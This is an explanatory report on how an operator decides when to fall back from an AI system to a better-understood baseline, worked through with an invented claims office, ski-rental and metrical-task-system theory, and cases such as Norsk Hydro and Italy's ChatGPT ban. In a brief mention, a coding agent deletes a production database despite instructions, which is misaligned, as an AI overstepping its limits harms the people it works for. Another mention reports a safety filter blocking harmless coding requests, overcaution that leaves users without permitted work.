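# When to take work back from an AI system: the cost and timing of falling back to a conservative baseline

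## What it means to fall back from an AI system

An organisation falls back from an AI system when it takes a task away from the system and returns it to a method it understands better. An insurer might hand claims back to its human assessors, or a software company might reinstall last month's version of a chatbot. Falling back is usually possible, but it usually costs money because the organisation has to find staff, restore their access and clear the backlog. If the AI later improves, bringing it back costs money again. The organisation also has to decide when to fall back without knowing how long the AI's problems will last.

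Much of the research on this problem never mentions AI. Since at least the early 1990s, computer scientists have studied systems that can do a job in several ways, where every change of method carries a penalty and nobody knows the next job in advance. Much of the useful vocabulary comes from that work.

The operator is the person or organisation that decides whether the AI or something else does the task. It does not have to be the company that built the AI. When an insurer rents a claims model from a vendor, for example, the insurer is the operator. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this party the delegator and argues that it should stay able to replace whoever is doing the work, even mid-task, when performance drops too far.

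The AI policy is the AI system as it acts on the task. Its quality can change without warning, for example when the vendor updates the model or the system starts receiving different kinds of cases. Even an unchanged model can perform badly for a while. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents whose mistakes cluster because a wrong output becomes part of the information the agent uses next.

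A fallback is the move from the AI policy to the better-understood alternative, and redelegation is the move back to the AI. Either move changes who does the work from then on but doesn't repair work already done. Yan and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. Taking the agent off the job would have prevented another deletion, but somebody would still have had to restore the data.

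### What the operator can return to

The alternative goes by the name of conservative baseline. Several quite different things can play the part:

- a human team, either the one that did the work before or a new one
- a simple rule, such as paying every claim under a set amount that comes with a receipt
- an earlier version of the software
- a reduced scope, where the AI keeps the easy cases and people take the rest
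- a full stop, where nobody does the task until further notice

Official guidance in the United States covers most of this range. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the national standards agency, includes processes for phasing out AI systems safely and contingency plans for failures in high-risk systems bought from third parties. Under the same framework, as quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, organisations should consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" and decide who is responsible for disengaging or deactivating a system. A control for generative AI, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-6.2-006*, adds that fallback may include manual processing. These provisions concern having a fallback, which is a separate problem from deciding when to use it and how much to give up for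 it.

"Conservative" here means better understood. The operator has a record of how the baseline behaves and a fair idea of how it goes wrong, but the baseline is not necessarily safer or cheaper. Yan and colleagues assume a human-directed regime that is more reliable than the autonomous AI and costs more to run. That is a reasonable starting point, but an operator has to check it against its own task. Even in their human regime, people work with AI suggestions, so some incidents remain. Reinstalling an earlier software version also brings back any security hole that the newer one closed. A full stop can do harm too, because it leaves claimants waiting for their money.

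### Running costs and switching costs

The decision depends on a running cost and a switching cost. The running cost recurs each period and includes the harm done by errors as well as wages and computing bills. The switching cost arises once for each fallback or redelegation. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) makes the same distinction for data centres. The running cost there includes the energy used by servers that are on and the delay to users when too few are on, while the switching cost arises each time the centre puts a server to sleep or moves its data.

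The example throughout this report is an invented claims office with invented figures. Its human team costs $100,000 a month. When wrong payments and other errors are counted, the AI costs less than that in good periods and more in bad ones.

| Who handles the claims | Month in a good spell | Month in a bad spell |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Human team | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Fallback costs the office $240,000 and redelegation costs $60,000, so a round trip comes to $300,000.

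An office that looked only at running costs would switch every time the AI moved between good and bad spells, spending $300,000 on a round trip to save $60,000 a month. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar problem in networks of AI agents, where a task can bounce between two barely qualified workers, and they suggest cooldown periods or rising fees to reduce it. The opposite mistake is to treat the switching cost as a reason never to switch. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, warns that organisations under productivity pressure "ratchet delegation upward", and requires that people be able to take work back "without friction or stigma". An operator can do a good deal to reduce the stigma but can rarely remove all the friction, and in the claims office taking the work back costs $240,000.

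Suppose the AI has just turned bad. Each bad month costs $60,000 more than the human team would have, and the total over the spell is the excess loss. If the office knew how long the spell would last, it could decide by comparing the excess loss with the cost of a round trip. It would keep using the AI through a one-month spell, because $60,000 is much less than a round trip costs. It would fall back at once if the spell were going to last ten months, because the excess loss would reach $600,000.

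### Deciding without knowing what comes next

The office doesn't know the length in advance. Each month it must decide what to do based only on what has happened so far. Computer scientists call this an online problem (the term has nothing to do with the internet), and they call a rule for making such decisions an online algorithm. A crude example is "Fall back after three bad months in a row."

There are two ways to judge such a rule. One is to assign probabilities to future events and minimise the expected cost, as Yan and colleagues do. Daniely and Mansour (2019) observe in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* that the answer then depends heavily on the assumptions behind the probabilities. The other way uses no forecast and compares the operator's cost with that of someone who knew the whole future.

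Suppose an AI is in charge on 1 January of a year with nine bad months followed by three good ones. The office follows the crude rule above and, once it falls back to the human team, keeps that team until December.

| Plan | Running cost | Switching cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month rule | $1,380,000 | $240,000 | $1,620,000 |
| AI all year | $1,560,000 | $0 | $1,560,000 |
| Human team all year | $1,200,000 | $240,000 | $1,440,000 |
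| Best plan in hindsight: human team for nine months, then the AI | $1,020,000 | $300,000 | $1,320,000 |

The crude rule does worse here than leaving the work with the AI system. It triggers the fallback only after three bad months. By then the losses have already happened, and falling back adds its own cost and takes the work away from the AI system just before its performance recovers.

The office paid 1,620 ÷ 1,320, or about 1.23, times as much that year as it would have under the best plan in hindsight. The competitive ratio of a rule is the worst such ratio over every possible sequence of months, give or take a fixed sum that does not grow with time. The worst sequence is easy to find for the policy of never leaving the AI. In a bad month the AI costs $160,000, and no plan costs less than $100,000. In a good month no option costs less than the AI. The office therefore never pays more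 than 1.6 times the lowest possible bill, and a long enough bad spell brings the ratio as close to 1.6 as one likes, so the competitive ratio of never falling back is 1.6.

Regret uses a humbler yardstick. It is the difference, in dollars, between what the operator paid and what the best single choice would have cost if the operator had held it throughout. In this year the best single choice was the human team, at $1,440,000 including the fallback in January, so the regret of the three-month rule is $180,000. (Daniely and Mansour's formal definition does not charge the fixed choice for getting into place, which would raise the figure to $420,000. It pays to ask which version somebody is using.)

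A low competitive ratio means that the operator does nearly as well as someone who knows the future and can switch whenever it helps, while low regret means only that the operator would have gained little by picking one way of working and sticking to it. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Andrew and colleagues proved that for one class of problems, where the options lie on a continuous scale, no algorithm can keep the competitive ratio bounded and also drive the average regret per period to zero. The claims office, however, has only two options. Daniely and Mansour showed that when the number of options is finite, a single randomised algorithm can match the best known competitive ratio and still have an average regret that shrinks towards zero.

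### The AI and the baseline as a task system

The standard model for this kind of switching is the metrical task system, which Borodin, Linial and Saks set out in 1992 in *An Optimal On-Line Algorithm for Metrical Task System*. It has a set of states, a cost for spending each step in each state, and a distance between states, which is the cost of moving between them. The states can represent different things. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2020) mentions actions, investment strategies and the configurations of a production machine. The claims office has two states, A for the AI and B for the baseline.

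Write cₜ(s) for the cost of spending month t in state s, and d(s, s′) for the cost of moving from s to s′. Staying put is free, so d(A, A) = d(B, B) = 0. The office's moves cost d(A, B) = $240,000 and d(B, A) = $60,000. At the start of month t the office is in state sₜ₋₁, sees the new costs, and picks sₜ. Over T months it pays

total cost = Σ [ d(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) + cₜ(sₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

The first term is the total switching cost, and the second is the total running cost. An online algorithm must choose sₜ using only the costs up to month t, while the best plan in hindsight is chosen all at once using the costs from every month.

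Strictly, "metrical" requires the distance to be the same in both directions, but here the two distances are $240,000 and $60,000. This hardly matters with two states, because the office can't fall back twice without redelegating in between. Charging $150,000 for each move would therefore change the total of any plan by at most $90,000, however many years it runs, and a fixed sum like that doesn't affect the competitive ratio.

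Borodin and colleagues proved that the best competitive ratio a deterministic rule can guarantee for n states is 2n − 1, or 3 for two states. To show that no lower ratio is possible, they used an opponent who always penalizes the operator's current state, so the operator incurs a loss whether it stays or moves.

The guarantee of 3 is a higher ratio than the 1.6 that the office gets by never falling back, but it holds for monthly costs of any size, which is why Borodin and colleagues themselves call it "unduly pessimistic". The 1.6 holds only if the AI never costs more than $160,000 a month. It also makes the policy look better than it is, because most of the bill on both sides of the ratio is money that no plan could have saved. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (Coşa and Eliáš, 2025) removes that money in a common way, by subtracting the cheaper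 state's cost from both states each month. Being in the wrong state then costs $60,000 a month and being in the right one costs nothing. The dollar gap between any two plans stays the same, but the ratios change. In the example year, the best plan pays only $300,000 for its round trip and the three-month rule pays $600,000, so the ratio rises from 1.23 to 2. For an office that never falls back, the ratio has no upper limit, because an endless bad spell costs it $60,000 every month while the clairvoyant pays for a single fallback. On this stricter accounting, a guarantee of 3 is worth having, and the natural way to look for one is a break-even rule, which waits until losses match the price of moving.

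The model makes the operator's choice easier in some respects than it would be in practice. In the model, the office sees each month's costs before choosing, whereas a wrongly paid claim may come to light half a year later. Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor notices incidents promptly, but they point out that delay lets incidents pile up before anyone takes over. The office in the model also knows the running cost of both states, although a human team that has stopped handling claims no longer produces a figure to compare. The model also keeps the distances fixed, but in a real office d(A, B) may rise for as long as the AI does the work. This is partly because of deskilling, the decline in people's unaided performance after a period of working with or through a machine. Falling back may therefore cost $240,000 this month and more next year.

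## Estimating what a fallback costs

The claims office expects to pay $240,000 to move its work from the AI to a human team and $60,000 to move it back. An operator should estimate such costs item by item, because a single guess tends to leave out costs that are not invoiced.

| Move | Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Recruitment and training | $110,000 | Ten assessors at $11,000 each |
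| Fallback | Double running | $60,000 | Three weeks of the team's pay before it takes over |
| Fallback | Backlog and lower quality | $50,000 | Overtime, interest on late payments, extra errors |
| Fallback | Contract exit | $20,000 | Fee for leaving the AI vendor early |
| Redelegation | Renewed validation | $40,000 | Testing the AI on recent claims |
| Redelegation | Parallel run | $20,000 | The AI processes live claims but doesn't decide them |

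Recruitment and training covers agency fees, background checks and the trainers' time. The new assessors' own pay during those weeks goes under double running, the cost of paying for two ways of working while only one does the job. If each assessor costs $8,000 a month, the team's pay comes to $80,000 a month, and its errors make up the other $20,000 of its running cost. Paying the team for three weeks before the handover costs about $60,000. The AI still decides the claims in those weeks, so its bill remains an ordinary running cost.

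New assessors work slowly at first and make more mistakes. The office estimates the cost at $30,000 for overtime and late-payment interest and $20,000 for wrong decisions. The estimate should include only mistakes above the team's usual rate, because the team's monthly running cost already covers the usual ones.

Redelegating work to the AI requires fresh validation because the vendor may have changed the AI in the meantime, and the claims may have changed too. In the parallel run, assessors keep deciding claims while somebody compares their decisions with the AI's. The $20,000 covers the vendor's fees and the comparison.

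The table leaves out hiring time. If the office needs two months to find ten assessors during a bad spell, the AI causes another $120,000 of excess loss before they can take over. That is a running cost, but the office should know about it before deciding.

### Sunk costs and costs that come round again

A cost is sunk when nothing the operator does now can recover it. The severance the office paid when it first replaced its assessors and the price of installing the AI are both sunk, so the estimate should exclude them. It should also exclude any vendor fees the office owes until December whatever it decides. The $20,000 for contract exit includes only what the office pays because it leaves.

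The office can avoid spending the $240,000 until it falls back, after which the cost is sunk. Keeping the ten newly trained people on won't recover that money, though the office may want to keep them to get its money's worth. The decision to redelegate depends on weighing the $60,000 a month that a recovered AI would save against the $60,000 cost of redelegating and the risk of having to pay for another fallback later.

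A second fallback may cost less than the first. An office pays for double running and backlog each time, but it pays for recruitment only if the assessors have left. If it brings the AI back and has to fall back again within a month, it might avoid most of the $110,000 recruitment cost and pay closer to $130,000 in total.

### Counting the AI's advantage once

In a good month the AI costs $60,000 less than the human team. The team's running cost of $100,000 a month already includes the savings lost in a fallback, so adding them separately would count them twice.

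If the AI is bad for four months out of six and good for two, an office that falls back at the start and stays with its human team pays $600,000 in running costs and $240,000 for the move, or $840,000 in total. Keeping the AI would have cost $720,000, so the fallback loses $120,000. If the office also adds two months of lost savings, it counts them twice, and its total appears to be $960,000 and its loss $240,000.

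Treating the whole fall in output during an AI outage as a switching cost is the same mistake. Part of the fall is disruption from the change, which is a switching cost. The rest is the loss of the tool's ordinary advantage, which would continue in every later month without the tool.

### Evidence from forced withdrawals

Cyberattacks, bans and outages are useful evidence because they remove a system on a date the operator didn't choose. Operators who choose the date may wait until a return is cheap or the system has become unbearable. But a sudden, short loss differs from a planned, permanent return. Without notice, operators can't run the old and new processes side by side, so the backlog is likely to be worse. And people who expect the system back soon can postpone work instead of hiring anyone.

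#### Norsk Hydro's return to manual production

On 19 March 2019 a cyberattack hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees. The company lost ordinary computer systems, not an AI, but it had to run much of its production by hand. Four of its five business areas kept producing close to normal, which Hydro attributed to "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". The fifth, Extruded Solutions, was running at about half its normal capacity two days after the attack, and Hydro was using stock to keep some deliveries going. A week after the attack it had reached 70–80%, but its Building Systems unit was almost at a standstill, according to Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M – $41M in the first week after cyberattack*.

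Hydro estimated early on that the first full week cost 300–350 million Norwegian kroner ($35–41 million). Most of that was lost margins and volumes in Extruded Solutions, which far exceeded the cost of extra labour in other areas. A company-wide average would therefore have been a poor guide to the cost of manual work in any one area.

Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) reports that the attack also disrupted some payroll, treasury and reporting systems. An operator estimating the cost of a fallback could easily forget functions like these. In mid-April, two business areas were still doing more work by hand than usual, and Hydro called full recovery "a complex and time-consuming process".

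Hydro's figure helps estimate the cost of a backlog when there is no warning. It is too high for a planned return, because the other computers would still work. But it may be too low in one respect, because a claims office has no stock of finished decisions to draw on.

#### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from the start of April 2023 until late that month. Researchers used activity on the code-hosting site GitHub to compare Italian programmers with programmers in countries that had no ban.

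*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users for four working days on either side of the ChatGPT ban. It found no significant overall effect on output, but the share of users who closed an issue (a logged bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.42%. Less experienced users did more work without ChatGPT, perhaps because its wrong answers had slowed them down or it had distracted them. The paper's first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a 50% drop in the likelihood of a software release over the first two business days, followed by a quick recovery. The same ban can therefore look severe or almost harmless depending on which output is measured.

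Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loss over a longer period in *Beyond Code*, which studied 88,022 users from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% when access ended, and developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Knowledge sharing, such as code reviews and discussions, rose by 9.6% when ChatGPT came back. They argue that a few days are too short to capture a cycle of designing, coding and testing, which seems right. The two studies still disagree about beginners, because Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT.

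A 6.4% loss on the claims team's $80,000 of monthly pay would be about $5,000 a month. The Italian result doesn't show that the office's $50,000 allowance for backlog and lower quality is too high, because the programmers lost only an aid, whereas the claims office would lose the system that does the whole job. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when Italy banned it, and the programmers had kept writing code themselves. They could also still use GitHub Copilot, a separate coding assistant, or get around the ban with a VPN.

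Share prices moved more. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. But share prices reflect investors' guesses about years of future profit, including the chance that a ban might last, so an operator can't use the 9% to estimate the cost of switching to a fallback.

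#### Outages lasting minutes or hours

ChatGPT outages are shorter still, and the best measurements of their effects come from stock trading. Researchers at Singapore Management University found that trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level during outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) looked only at small investors, in five-minute intervals, and found 5.6% less volume and 6.3% fewer trades. Some people evidently stop or wait when the AI is down instead of doing the analysis themselves. But a skipped trade isn't necessarily a loss, whereas an unpaid claim still has to be dealt with the next day.

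The evidence on how outages affect programmers is mostly anecdotal. Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* describes a programmer who, when Anthropic's Claude went down, turned to other tasks because he thought coding by hand might be slower. That was a sensible response to a short outage, but it would not work for long.

The Italian figures also predate today's coding agents. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers and found that successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of code changes by 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. If losing the tools exactly reversed those gains, code changes would fall by about 64% and releases by about 23%. Nobody has shown that it would, and people who are out of practice might do worse. Still, an operator estimating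 the loss from a withdrawal should count the output customers receive, which for the claims office means correctly settled claims.

#### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and a later post explain that the company disabled both models for everyone that day because it could not check nationality in real time. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

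Falling back was probably easy for most customers. They had used the models for only three days, and Anthropic's other models still worked, so many could go back to what they had been using the week before. Finding every place where the new model was in use may have been harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warned that the controls could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that sent data to the model. An operator without a list of such connections has to include the work of making one in its estimate.

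Fable 5's return is better evidence for the $40,000 of renewed validation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added a safety filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often and sent them to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, recounts complaints that performance had dropped. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in June would have had good reason to retest it in July, even though its name was the same.

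Operators may face more withdrawals of this kind. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now in effect decides when the most powerful models may be released. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (2026) noted in October that the government had still not published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. An operator therefore can't count on notice, and should estimate the cost of a fallback without notice as well as a planned one.

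### Where estimates go wrong

In the claims office, falling back and later returning to the AI system costs $300,000 in total, so a fallback pays for itself only if the bad spell lasts at least five months. A common mistake is to count only severance and rehiring. The old severance is sunk and recruitment and training come to $110,000, so the break-even point would seem to be just under two months. If the office acted on that figure and the spell lasted three months, it would save $180,000 in running costs but spend $300,000 on the two moves, for a net loss of $120,000.

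Lost output made up most of the early estimate at Hydro, but backlog is easy to overlook because no supplier bills for it. A backlog can also last much longer than the gap that caused it. Suppose the AI becomes unavailable overnight and the office needs two months to assemble a team. Two months of claims will then be waiting, and if the team can handle 20% more claims than arrive each month, it will need ten months to clear them. The $50,000 in the table assumes an orderly handover and would be far too low in this case.

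Operators may also assume that former staff are available. Suppose the office expects six of its old assessors to return after a $2,000 refresher each and budgets for four new recruits at the full $11,000, for a total of $56,000 in recruitment and training. If none of the six returns, the budget is $54,000 short, and every extra month of searching in a bad spell costs another $60,000. Some companies have rehired former staff, but people may have found other jobs or not want the old one back.

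Even people who still have the skills may refuse to work without AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do, began a new study of programmers' productivity in August 2025, and significantly more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Declining a study is easier than giving up a salary, so this is weak evidence of how many would refuse a job. It is still a reason to ask former staff whether they would come back before budgeting for them.

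## Setting a trigger when the future is unknown

The claims office needs a trigger, a condition agreed in advance for taking the work away from the AI. Without one, its managers have to argue the case again every month, and they will always be tempted to wait one more. The crude rule of three bad months in a row is a trigger, but the number three isn't based on the office's costs. A better way to choose the number comes from a puzzle about renting skis.

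### The break-even rule

In the ski-rental problem, a skier doesn't know how many days they will ski. Each morning they can rent skis for one unit of money, or buy a pair for b units and pay nothing after that. Renting is cheaper for a short holiday and buying is cheaper for a long one, but the skier learns the holiday's length only when it ends. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) treats the problem as the standard example of a large family of rent-or-buy decisions, which includes renting cloud servers and buying parking permits.

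Keeping a bad AI is like renting, since it costs the office $60,000 more each month than the human team would, while falling back is like buying, since the office pays $240,000 once to stop the excess loss. The comparison covers a single bad spell and omits the cost of bringing the AI back, so it best suits an AI that the office doesn't expect to use again.

The break-even rule is to keep the AI until the total excess loss equals the cost of the fallback, and then switch. At $60,000 a month, that takes four months. Because the threshold is an amount of money, the office would switch after two months if the AI were losing $120,000 a month.

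To see how good this is, let F be the cost of the fallback and L the excess loss from keeping the AI for the whole spell. Someone who knew L in advance would incur only the smaller of the two.

- If L is less than F, the office never reaches its trigger. It pays L, and so does the clairvoyant.
- If L is F or more, the office loses F while it waits and then pays F to leave. It pays 2F in total, and the clairvoyant pays F.

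The office therefore never pays more than twice what the clairvoyant pays. At worst it pays $480,000 against $240,000.

No other fixed trigger has a lower worst-case ratio. Suppose the office falls back once it has lost some other amount, k. In the worst case, the AI recovers just after the office falls back. The office's total loss is then k + F, while the clairvoyant's is the smaller of k and F.

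| Office leaves after | Office pays at worst | Clairvoyant pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bad months | $360,000 | $120,000 | 3 |
| 3 bad months | $420,000 | $180,000 | 2.33 |
| 4 bad months | $480,000 | $240,000 | 2 |
| 6 bad months | $600,000 | $240,000 | 2.5 |
| 8 bad months | $720,000 | $240,000 | 3 |

Textbooks often give a figure slightly below 2 because their skier knows each morning that there will be skiing that day, and so buys on day b after renting for only b − 1 days. An office that knew in advance that its fourth month would be bad could leave before that month began and pay at most $420,000, or 1.75 times the clairvoyant's bill. This advantage shrinks and the ratio approaches 2 as the time between decisions gets shorter.

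The worst case depends on a spell ending at exactly the wrong moment for a known trigger. An operator can lower the expected cost of that case by drawing the trigger at random when the spell begins. Karlin and colleagues designed a rule of this kind, and Kumar and colleagues give its expected ratio as e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, which is the best possible. The office would draw a figure between $0 and $240,000, and a figure near the top would be about 2.7 times as likely as one near the bottom. The average trigger is about $140,000, so a long spell costs about $380,000 on average instead of $480,000.

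That is an average over many draws. An office that draws a very low trigger might pay $240,000 to escape a spell that would have ended the next week, and its managers would struggle to defend the decision. The idea is more practical for a company with many offices, which can give each one a fixed trigger and spread the triggers out. *Stay or Switch* (Zhai, Chau and Chen, 2019) makes the same suggestion for a service that advises many households on their electricity plans.

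### Adding a forecast

The break-even rule uses no information about the future, but an operator often has some. For example, a vendor might promise a fix in two months or admit that it will take a year.

The simplest rule is to trust the vendor's forecast completely. The office would leave at once if the forecast loss were $240,000 or more, and otherwise stay until the fix arrived. Kumar and colleagues prove that this rule costs at most what the clairvoyant would pay plus the error in the forecast, so a small error does little harm. But if the vendor promises two months and takes two years, the office loses $1,440,000 when it could have left for $240,000, and the ratio of those two amounts grows without limit as the delay gets longer.

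Researchers describe this trade-off with two numbers. Consistency is the competitive ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness is the competitive ratio when the forecast can be wrong by any amount. Trusting the forecast completely gives a consistency of 1, the best possible, but no finite robustness. The break-even rule has a ratio of 2 on both measures.

Kumar and colleagues first published a compromise in 2018. The operator picks a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning more trust in the forecast. If the forecast loss is F or more, the operator leaves once the actual loss reaches λF. If the forecast loss is less than F, the operator stays until the actual loss reaches F/λ. With λ = 0.5, the office leaves after two bad months when the vendor forecasts a long spell, and after eight when the vendor forecasts a short one.

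| Forecast | Actual spell | Office pays | Clairvoyant pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | A year | $360,000 | $240,000 | 1.5 |
| Long | Two months | $360,000 | $120,000 | 3 |
| Short | Three months | $180,000 | $180,000 | 1 |
| Short | A year | $720,000 | $240,000 | 3 |

The consistency is 1.5 and the robustness is 3. For other values of λ, they are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ. An office that trusted its vendor more and chose λ = 0.25 would get a consistency of 1.25 and a robustness of 5. At λ = 1, the forecast no longer matters and the rule becomes the break-even rule.

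The office has to choose λ before it knows how good the forecast is. In their survey of this field, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress that an operator who wants to adjust its trust along the way needs some sign of the error that it can observe in time, and a separate proof that adjusting works. The office can sensibly base its first choice on how well the vendor has kept earlier promises. Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe the vendor can't replace the rule, because half the time the office would still be waiting for a fix that might never come, and the average ratio would have no upper limit.

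### Limits on what a forecast can buy

Wei and Zhang (2020) prove in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no deterministic rule can have a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness below 3. Two earlier papers had reached the same result.

The argument is short. Suppose the vendor forecasts a year of trouble, and the office insists on paying no more than 1.5 times the clairvoyant's bill if the vendor is right. The clairvoyant would leave immediately for $240,000, so the office can spend at most $360,000. The fallback takes $240,000 of that, which means the office must leave before it has lost more than $120,000. Now suppose the vendor was wrong and the AI recovers just as the office leaves. The office has paid $360,000 and the clairvoyant only $120,000, so the ratio is 3. If the office leaves even earlier, the ratio is higher still. In general,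 anyone who insists on 1 + λ when the forecast is right must accept at least 1 + 1/λ when it is wrong. (The exact bound is slightly lower when a fallback costs only a few periods' losses.)

This proof holds only for forecasts well past the break-even point, which for λ = 0.5 means more than six months. With shorter forecasts, the office can do better. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) gives a rule that adapts to the forecast. If the vendor forecasts five months, the office waits five months and leaves only if the AI is still bad. It then pays 1.25 times the clairvoyant's bill if the vendor is right and 2.25 times at worst, compared with 1.5 and 3 times before.

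If the vendor forecasts less than four months, the office can keep the break-even trigger. It then pays the same as the clairvoyant if the forecast is right, and at most twice as much if it is wrong. Waiting eight months, as the λ rule requires, saves nothing if the forecast is right and raises the worst case to three times what the clairvoyant pays.

Waiting longer does help when the vendor is only a little late. Suppose the vendor promises a fix in three months and delivers it in five. An office willing to wait eight months pays $300,000 in excess loss and keeps its AI, which now works again. An office with a four-month trigger pays $480,000 and has moved to its human team a month before the fix. If a vendor usually delivers, but late, the operator has a reason to wait longer than the break-even rule suggests.

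Random triggers improve the trade-off between consistency and robustness but don't remove it. At λ = 0.5, the randomised rule from Kumar and colleagues has a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.54 when the loss from falling back equals many periods' losses. Wei and Zhang also prove that no randomised rule can improve one of these figures without worsening the other.

The vendor might give odds instead of a date, such as a 70% chance of a fix by March. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies such forecasts and measures the extra cost in money instead of as a ratio. Relying on a forecast is still risky even when it is this detailed. Any rule that costs at most about √b extra when the odds are right can cost on the order of b log b extra when they are wrong, where b is again the price of buying measured in days of rent.

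#### When partial trust gains almost nothing

In some problems, a compromise between trusting and ignoring the forecast has little benefit. Hsu and Tseng (2025), in *Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice*, study a device that reports its status to a nearby receiver. The receiver's information goes stale, and the penalty for staleness grows until the device sends an update. Each update uses energy, but the amount varies, and the device must decide whether to send without knowing how much the update will use. It receives advice from a machine-learning model on when to send.

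The result depends on R, the highest possible cost of an update divided by the lowest. These are the best ratios that a rule can guarantee when updates are expensive:

| Range of update costs | Trust parameter | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 (always the same) | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| R = 1 (always the same) | 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.54 |
| R = 10 | 1 | 10.51 | 10.51 |
| R = 10 | 0.5 | 10.25 | 20.50 |

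When the cost is always the same, the figures match those for ski rental with a random trigger, and partial trust gives a real improvement. When the cost can vary tenfold, partial trust improves the consistency by about 2% but nearly doubles the worst-case ratio. Hsu and Tseng conclude that for large R the device should either follow the advice completely or ignore it.

A fallback differs from a status update in several ways. For example, the device sends updates repeatedly and has no human team to hand the work to. But the office can be just as unsure of its switching cost. If it thinks a fallback might cost anything from $100,000 to $1 million, it makes sense to narrow that estimate before choosing between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6.

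### Allowing the AI to return

So far, we have assumed that the office stops using the AI permanently. If the AI might recover, the office also needs a trigger for redelegation, and it has to choose the two triggers together. If they are too close, the office will repeatedly incur the cost of switching back and forth, but if they are too far apart, it will spend long periods using the worse option.

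The best deterministic rule uses a running account that computer scientists call the work function. Borodin and colleagues define it for each state as the lowest cost at which somebody with hindsight could have handled everything so far and ended up in that state. Write wₜ(A) for the lowest cost of ending month t with the AI in charge, and wₜ(B) for the lowest cost of ending it with the human team. Each month the office updates both:

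wₜ(A) = min[ wₜ₋₁(A) + cₜ(A), wₜ₋₁(B) + cₜ(B) + d(B, A) ]

wₜ(B) = min[ wₜ₋₁(B) + cₜ(B), wₜ₋₁(A) + cₜ(A) + d(A, B) ]

The first option on each line is to spend the month in that state. The second is to spend it in the other state and switch at the end.

Switching costs limit the gap between the two accounts. A month that ends with the human team can end with the AI instead for another $60,000, so wₜ(A) is never more than $60,000 above wₜ(B). Switching the other way costs $240,000, so wₜ(B) is never more than $240,000 above wₜ(A). The gap wₜ(A) − wₜ(B) therefore lies between −$240,000 and +$60,000, a range of $300,000, which is the cost of a round trip.

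The gap is easier to follow as a tally that runs from $0 to $300,000. It starts at $0 with the AI in charge. A bad month adds $60,000 and a good month subtracts $60,000, but the tally always stays within those limits. The office falls back when the tally reaches $300,000, redelegates when it returns to $0, and otherwise changes nothing.

Here is a spell with one good month in the middle:

| Month | AI's performance | Tally at month's end | Action |
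|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | $60,000 | Keep the AI |
| 2 | Bad | $120,000 | Keep the AI |
| 3 | Good | $60,000 | Keep the AI |
| 4 | Bad | $120,000 | Keep the AI |
| 5 | Bad | $180,000 | Keep the AI |
| 6 | Bad | $240,000 | Keep the AI |
| 7 | Bad | $300,000 | Fall back |

Without the good month, the office would have left after five bad months, one later than under the break-even rule. The difference comes from the $60,000 cost of redelegation, which the clairvoyant now also has to pay to bring the AI back. After the fallback, the office doesn't bring the AI back until good months have outnumbered bad ones by five. At a tally of $120,000, it might be using either the AI or the human team, depending on which end the tally reached last. Engineers call this dependence on history hysteresis, and many thermostats use it to avoid switching a boiler on and off too often.

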